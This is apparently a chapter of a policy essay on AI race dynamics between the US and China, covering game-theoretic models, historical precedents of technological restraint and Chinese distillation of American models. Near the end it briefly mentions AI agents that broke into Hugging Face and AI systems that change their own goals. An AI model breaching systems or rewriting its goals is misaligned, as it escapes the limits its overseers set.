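Some arguments for racing depend on what the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over countries without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument, and also assumes that governments understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. It concludes from these assumptions that racing would threaten the survival of the countries that race.

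The danger begins before anyone has built a superintelligence. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack American data centres while it still could. China might not attack if it didn't understand the threat, but then it would have no reason to race either. Secrecy might help, but such a large project would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked information to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a close race, which would leave neither country time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

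Even if the United States avoids a war, it still has to control the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very fast jump in capability would bring a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or disrupt slower progress. But such a jump would leave little time to check whether existing methods of control still work.

If the system obeys its builders, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over its rivals, and could use that advantage to seize power. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy even if it won a race meant to protect democracy from China.

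This argument works best against people who expect a decisive military advantage. A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth, or that expects to gain a modest lead over decades, can reject that premise and avoid most of the trap. But it then has much less reason to hurry, because coming second would be less serious.

Katzke and Futerman treat the choice as an assurance game. In their illustration, two countries that cooperate get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even imperfect inspections could provide enough confidence. The threshold is this low because they assume cooperation is so much better than racing. In the more dangerous race in the first table, a developer would need to be about 34% confident that its rival would cooperate, and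 in the less dangerous one no amount of confidence would be enough.

They also describe a case that favours racing. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it. But with the same priorities, they would hold back if an agreement reduced the 20% to below 10%. They wouldn't have to trust China completely or care about anyone outside the United States.

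Inspections that prove a country is complying may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI and the economy wouldn't yet depend on superintelligence. Their argument has become less convincing since 2024, because companies now use the models they sell to help build the next ones.

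### How belief in a race can create one

In an assurance game, people can start a race just by expecting one. In the more dangerous race in the first table, a developer that sees a 50% chance of its rival pacing should pace, for an expected payoff of about 0.26 instead of 0.23. If somebody convinces it that the chance is only 25%, it should race, because racing now gives 0.165 and pacing about 0.15. The prize and the danger haven't changed. Its rival then sees it racing, concludes that the warnings were right, and races too.

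Before today's language models existed, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

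*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer based on research its writer co-wrote, describes how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal.

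The warning could still be true even though companies profit from it, and some of the people who give it surely believe it. A single anecdote suggests that the warnings affect the other side. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

Better information about China would not end the race, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the contest between the United States and China largely a fiction but describes a real race among companies, most of them American. Expectations about China matter more to governments, which might regulate those companies if they were less afraid of losing.

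In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if it were sure its rivals wouldn't, so reassuring it about them makes no difference. Stopping it would require changing what it gains by racing or how dangerous it thinks racing is.

### Which game the developers are in

Remarks by company leaders offer some evidence. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and Amodei said a slower pace would be better for the world. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, also in Transformer, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh concluded from the same remarks that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which makes the situation an assurance game.

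The remarks fit both games, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would carry on if its rivals had really stopped and it could do so secretly. An executive's answer would be weak evidence, since every executive has a reason to promise restraint.

Behaviour is better evidence. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incidents, Anthropic could have tried to pull ahead, but it paused some of its own, as one would expect in an assurance game. But both companies had faults to fix, so pausing may have been in each one's interest whatever the other did. A clearer test would be a long pause by one company when its rivals had no urgent repairs to make.

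The size of the prize is also uncertain. So far, several companies have stayed in business while trailing the leader by a few months, which suggests that a lone racer might get much less than 90%. If recursive self-improvement let the first company leave all the others behind, the winner's share would be much larger, and so would the temptation to race. But Amodei and many of the employees who signed the July letter expect the danger to be greatest then, which would reduce that temptation.

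In July 2025, *Against racing to AGI* could still deny that a race to AGI had begun, although a congressional commission had already recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump has spoken as though second place were worth almost nothing. Such public statements show how politicians want others to see the contest, but they are weaker evidence of what a president would do if inspectors could show that China had stopped.

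The developers may disagree about how dangerous the race is. Suppose one of the two developers in the first table believes the figures for the more dangerous race, and the other believes those for the less dangerous one. The less worried developer will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would keep to a joint slowdown if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it expects to get 0.04 by pacing and 0.10 by racing. It races too, even though it believes doing so raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

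## Have powerful technologies been restrained before?

Barnett and colleagues think governments can't forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. We can test that claim by looking at whether rivals have held back from such technologies in the past.

People can restrain a technology by preventing it, delaying it, or allowing it but controlling who has it and what they do with it. Supporters of a halt to superintelligence need prevention, at least until somebody knows how to control superintelligence, while supporters of pacing need only delay.

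### Countries that could have built the bomb

Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than could have, though Barnett and colleagues count these weapons among the failures of restraint. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970" there might be ten nuclear powers, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (quoted in Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

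Kennedy's forecast makes restraint look more successful than it was, because his own experts expected nuclear weapons to spread less than he did. In June 1963 the US intelligence agencies concluded that the weapons would not spread widely within ten years, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. Their estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, examined eight candidates, of which China, Israel and India later built weapons and Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany did not.

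Those five countries could have built a bomb. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reprints a table that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave Kennedy that February. It put Canada one to two years from a first test, Sweden two to three, West Germany four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six. McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb, and he rated Canada, Italy and Japan low or very low. Their restraint is therefore weaker evidence than that of West Germany, whose motivation he called moderate, or Sweden, which did serious work on a bomb before giving it up. But he also rated India low, and India tested a device in 1974.

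Deliberate policy is part of the explanation. The Soviet Union forbade its allies to build nuclear weapons, and the United States made nonproliferation a priority under President Johnson. By 1985, Lavoy reports, American analysts thought that nuclear weapons had become more expensive to develop and that governments expected to gain less from them. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan much of the security that their own weapons would have provided. Barnett and colleagues could call that protection a substitute, which their rule allows for, but diplomats had to negotiate it, and Barnett and colleagues themselves say that nuclear weapons have no substitute.

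Some governments started nuclear weapons programmes and later abandoned them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that they abandoned most of them.

All this controls who has the bomb, but nobody prevented its invention. Similar control might be far too little for AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by a group that researches the future of AI, points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units in use, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the world would not survive even one superintelligence, though it has so far survived nine states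 having nuclear weapons.

Nuclear arms control is also weakening. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and that in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

### Thirty years with few nuclear tests

A limit on AI training would resemble a nuclear test ban more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, because a test ban restrains countries that already have the technology and want to improve it. The first test ban, in 1963, covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The nuclear powers continued testing underground (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

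The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all test explosions but has never entered into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Governments have still mostly behaved as if it applied. CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than a dozen since 1996, with the last confirmed one set off by North Korea in September 2017. CTBTO monitors the ban with a network of more than 300 stations, which can reliably detect an explosion of about half a kiloton, by its reckoning a twentieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

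Smaller nuclear tests could escape notice. In February 2026 an American official accused China of hiding a very small one in June 2020, though PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) says no other government has confirmed the accusation. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

The test ban is about the closest precedent for rivals halting the development of something they all value. But the major powers stopped testing only after long series of tests had given them weapons they trusted, and computer simulations could then replace some further tests. AI companies would also keep their existing models under a halt, but the advantage they want would come from models they haven't trained yet.

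### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its own. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a convention that banned them. At the same time, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

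*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Another account from FAS estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Outsiders learned its full extent only in the 1990s, after defectors described it (Chas, 2022). The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 parties but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

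The substitute test explains only half of this. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because the United States had nuclear weapons, which were a more dependable deterrent. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government may therefore want a weapon that adds little to its security, especially if it expects not to be caught. This is a warning against any AI treaty that relies on governments' promises without checking that they keep them.

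### Where substitutes existed

The world has had more success with ozone-destroying chemicals. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which cut production in stages. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

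Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries paid poorer ones to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Violations could also be detected. In 2018 researchers measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

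AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible example of resisted temptation that the group has not investigated. CFCs were easy to give up because chemical companies could sell replacements, so the case fits the rule that Barnett and colleagues propose. But the payments and trade restrictions also changed what a country would gain by refusing to join the treaty, and an AI treaty could be designed to do the same.

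Nuclear power also had substitutes, though giving it up was expensive. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and in 2011, after Fukushima, Germany decided to close its plants. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for an accident but rarely credit them for approving something that works.

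Building fewer nuclear plants also slowed the technology. Costs had been falling as engineers gained experience, but regulation and public opposition began to interrupt that process around 1970. AI may be harder to slow this way, since developers can learn a great deal from models they never release. France could keep building reactors without threatening Italy, which could burn gas instead, but a country that did without advanced AI might not find an equally good alternative.

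### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Human cloning and heritable gene editing would both bring benefits too slowly to test Barnett and colleagues' rule.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites human genetic modification as a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

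The restraint on heritable gene editing survived He Jiankui's breach because nobody needed to copy him. Two edited children did not put any other country at a disadvantage, and parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have embryos screened instead. A secret superintelligence project would be different because each rival would fear losing everything by waiting.

Mirror bacteria are a closer parallel. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread unchecked by natural predators. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life themselves, said nobody should create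 one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Like superintelligence, a mirror bacterium has not been built and would endanger its builders along with everyone else. But the scientists thought it was at least a decade away, so their call has not really been tested yet. They also give up fairly little, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell.

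In 1974 leading biologists called a moratorium on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions and let most of the work resume. This is a good precedent for slowing AI development, because they used a delay of months to write rules. But hardly any companies had money at stake in that research, whereas today's AI developers have a great deal.

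### The technologies nobody remembers

A handful of famous cases can't show how often restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. They include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

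Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies have been restrained because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but rarely remember machines that were never built. When a government gives up a technology, later observers also tend to assume it could never have worked.

Not every abandoned technology is an example of restraint. Armies with nuclear weapons had little need for "death dust", radioactive material spread as a weapon, or for larger bombs when smaller ones could already destroy any city. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Such cases are weak evidence of what people do when they badly want a technology.

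AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because it would harm others. By October 2023 the group had investigated only three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that.

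AI Impacts admits that this evidence has a serious weakness, because it is often unclear who would have captured the value. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across the world. A drug company that got its Covid vaccine approved two months sooner might not have sold many more doses. An AI company can charge for its models, so it has a much stronger reason to build them.

Norms can also break down suddenly. Scientists long avoided researching geoengineering, but once a prominent scientist broke the taboo, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

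Grace's better argument against inevitability is that even highly beneficial technologies that nobody opposes can arrive slowly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. However, Grace was writing in December 2022, before companies had committed trillions of dollars to AI, and AI is now far from neglected.

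### Two mistaken races

Countries have sometimes built a weapon quickly because they wrongly believed that a rival was about to build it. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two such cases, drawing mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to press for an atomic programme. Szilárd hated the idea of nuclear weapons but feared that Hitler would get them first. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American project kept growing, and in its peak year it used 0.4% of the country's output.

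The National Security Archive calls the fear of a German bomb "a real, if short-lived, apprehension". By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious programme. Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three months after Germany surrendered.

The second mistake followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. A month later the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty.

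Belfield thinks these beliefs may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Nobody can check those figures, but there is some evidence for them. The Soviet Union got its bomb in 1949 partly by spying on the Manhattan Project, so a later American bomb would probably have meant a later Soviet one.

Belfield also suggests that the Soviet biological programme was partly a mistaken race, because Moscow assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 convention. Leitenberg's interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists cast doubt on at least one version of this. He concluded that false information American agents had spread about US weapons did not influence the Soviet decision to break the convention. Sometimes a government races for reasons that don't depend on its rival, and reassurance wouldn't have stopped it.

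Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, and it took four years. These cases therefore give little reason to assume that a rival isn't racing, but they do show the value of paying for reliable information about it and deciding in advance what would count as evidence that the race is over. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such plan, and most of them kept working after their original reason for building the bomb had gone.

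### How AI compares

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| Technology | Advantage to whoever has it | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Who restrained it, and how | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and quick | Allies' protection, for some countries | Fairly easy for tests, harder for secret work | Superpowers, through treaties, pressure and guarantees | Control of who has them since the 1960s, now weakening |
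| Nuclear tests | Large for newcomers, smaller for established powers | Simulation, once a country has test data | Easy above half a kiloton | Governments, through a treaty not yet in force | Very few tests since 1996 |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for some | Very hard | Governments, through a convention without inspectors | Mixed since 1972, with one enormous violation |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Small and slow | Embryo screening | Hard until a birth becomes public | Scientists' norms and national laws | Near-prevention for about 30 years |
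| CFCs | Small | Good replacements | Fairly easy, from the air | Governments, through a treaty with payments and trade limits | Near-elimination since 1987 |
| Nuclear power | Large but spread out | Coal, gas, other sources | Easy | Voters and regulators, country by country | Delay for decades, and prevention in some countries |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably small | Chemical synthesis | Hard | Scientists, by a public appeal | Prevention, but only since 2024 |
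| Superintelligence | Very large if it can be controlled | Existing AI, for many uses | Easy for the largest sites, hard for small ones | Nobody yet | None |

The size and speed of the advantage AI offers make it harder to restrain, and the table leaves out another obstacle. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from each model on the way to superintelligence, and several of them are competing. Of these conditions, only public dislike has become more favourable to restraint since Maas wrote.

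The nuclear test ban is the best precedent overall. A few rivals accepted limits on improving something with great military value, instruments can detect large violations but not small ones, and the limits have largely held for thirty years without a treaty in force. But it is a precedent only for delay, because the bombs already existed and the ban left them in place. The nearest parallel for prevention is mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet had a strong reason to build.

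None of these cases involves a technology that offered a very large, quick advantage and was stopped before anyone had it, so they don't disprove the narrow version of Barnett and colleagues' rule. But Drago's complaint that nothing could disprove that version still applies.

Preventing a technology from being developed might be easier than stopping its spread afterwards. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that copying a technology is much simpler than inventing it, because innovation depends on money, skilled people and stable laws, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract innovation. The Manhattan Project shows that a determined government can pay for innovation itself. But the leading AI developers work in a few countries whose governments could regulate them now, and distillation will make copying easier once a stronger model is on sale.

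Grace adds that if superintelligence would destroy its makers, it is worthless to them, and no one has an economic incentive to build it. This is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' rule, which applies only to technologies that help whoever adopts them. But the people deciding whether to build superintelligence have to believe that it would destroy them. The biologists who stopped working on mirror life did so because they were convinced that their own research was dangerous.

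## Would China carry on if the United States slowed down?

American leaders could come to believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse to slow down, because they expect China to carry on. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this reason for opposing a moratorium, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

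Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too, whether they wanted it or not. This possibility is missing from the objection, which depends on China's speed being fixed.

### The size of the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, tried to work out how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

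The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from past progress that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

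A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch's average compares models by public release date and relies mostly on models from before 2026. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap because American companies often delay releasing their best models. More recent estimates show the gap both narrowing and widening. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in the summer that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as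 models may fall behind* suggested the gap might be growing to nine months.

The compute figure varies too. In August, IFP itself put the American advantage at about tenfold, which would give a lead of about 11 months instead of 13, at 3.25 months per doubling. The same report says stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead, but this number comes from "a US industry estimate", and the American AI industry wants the government to help stop distillation.

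"Seven months behind" also describes the past, meaning that American models were as good seven months ago as Chinese models are now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier is different and harder to estimate. If American companies halted, Chinese developers would have to close the gap with their own compute and with nobody ahead of them to copy, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects them to need about a year.

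### What a follower gets from the leader

Distillation saves compute because a follower can skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning and train on the leader's successful attempts. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

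Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had found three of them using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, because followers gain in other ways as well. They can read about techniques that American companies have already proved, steal those techniques, or hire people who have used them. They can also wait to buy training data and practice environments, which sellers offer much more cheaply a few months after frontier companies have paid a premium for them.

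A follower still needs compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A small model can't hold all of a large model's knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving during that time.

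Chinese developers may owe some of the six or so months they recover to their own innovations. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Epoch doubts that Chinese developers innovate faster than the Americans, who can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much. The source of China's progress matters because an American slowdown would deprive Chinese developers only of what they take from American companies.

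*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, while the big improvements come from the reinforcement learning that follows. It adds that Chinese companies distil because it is cheap, and could pay Chinese experts to write similar data if they had to. That seems right about the data, but the reinforcement learning needs compute, and money spent on experts isn't available for chips.

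### An accidental experiment

In the autumn of 2026 American companies made distillation much harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and getting better at detecting suspicious accounts. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If Chinese developers depend on American models as much as IFP thinks, their progress should have begun to slow.

There are signs that they have. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the work partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is probably the most direct evidence so far, but the source is anonymous, and AI companies miss release dates for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month that it says performs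 like one several times larger. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

The safeguards may not last, either. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company can hide a model's reasoning but not the code the model writes for a customer, and a distiller can run that code to check that it works.

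If the safeguards against distillation do last, an American slowdown will do much less to slow China. While Chinese developers copy American models, a slower American frontier leaves them with less to copy. Once they can't copy, they will be further behind, but their progress will no longer depend on American models. The United States will then have a larger lead, but will lose it faster if it slows down.

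### Slower training or later releases

The effect of a slowdown on the US lead depends on what companies slow. A government could limit the inputs to AI research, for example by capping the compute companies use to make models more capable. Or it could let research continue but make companies test each new model for longer before releasing it.

Limits on inputs would reduce the American lead less than one might expect, because capabilities rise with each doubling of compute rather than with each extra chip. The table uses IFP's figures, before any distillation, to show the lead if American developers gave up part of their research compute while Chinese developers kept all of theirs. The lead would shrink to these levels gradually, as companies trained new models under the limit.

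| Research compute that American developers give up | Remaining advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months |
| Half | 8 times | About 10 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| Seven-eighths | 2 times | About 3 months |
| Fifteen-sixteenths | None | None |

If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, giving up three-quarters would bring Chinese developers level with American ones. Distillation would probably recover less, since a model gains little from distilling one that is barely better. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

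That may be true of moderate limits, but some proposals are much stricter. The AI Futures Project has suggested leaving companies only about 5% of their compute for improving capabilities. If a company uses 60% for this today, the rule would cut that to a twelfth of its current level, and by the same arithmetic the American lead would fall to about six weeks. A rule that strict would need China's agreement or have to be brief.

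Delaying American releases would affect Chinese developers more than American ones. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to distil it, while the Americans could use it in their own research at once. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese AI would stay about the same and might widen.

But customers would compare the newest Chinese models with American models that were already six months old, and politicians might conclude that China had caught up. American companies would also lose some sales. And a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it does nothing about a dangerous model inside the company that built it.

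Amodei's proposed waiting period has the opposite weakness. It would stop a company from using a new model in research for 60 to 90 days, but if the company could sell the model during that time, a Chinese rival could be distilling it. Requiring companies to delay release for the same period would remove the rival's advantage.

### Whether China can get the chips

All these estimates assume that China remains short of compute. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The smuggled share is highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third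 of China's total. If the true number is near the top of that range, the American advantage is smaller than IFP thinks.

Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required licences to supply large amounts of advanced computing from overseas data centres to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which rents much of its compute abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that rented compute. Bigger companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find capacity in countries that are harder to monitor.

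China's own chips can't fill the gap yet. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese memory makers are also struggling, and at one, only a fifth of the output of a key component is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

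China's position should improve with time. Epoch thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years but is far less sure about what happens after that. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* accepts that if the decisive acceleration in AI came only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, partly because it has plenty of electricity. The objection to the United States slowing down alone is therefore fairly weak against a slowdown of several months. It is much stronger against one of several years, because a long halt would give China time to build the chips it lacks.

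### What China says about slowing down

Chinese officials and scientists have mostly rejected the American calls. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said development is paramount. The Spanish technology site Xataka, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that he would regulate how reliable AI systems are and restrict only those that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants evidence and the market to set the pace. He favours strict safety rules like those in civil aviation and would make companies report incidents.

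Gao's exception could matter more than his slogan, because an AI that rewrites its own goals is close to what Amodei fears from full recursive self-improvement. The two might agree on a limit for that kind of system while disagreeing about everything else. They would have trouble defining which systems the limit covers, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already done something their designers never intended, and a strict reading of Gao's rule might cover models that companies sell today.

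The Global Times treats the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst it quotes, says American companies want everyone else to slow down while they continue, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic has since postponed a training run until January at the earliest, though it can end the delay at any time. Amodei made the suspicion easy to believe when he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay that proposed pacing.

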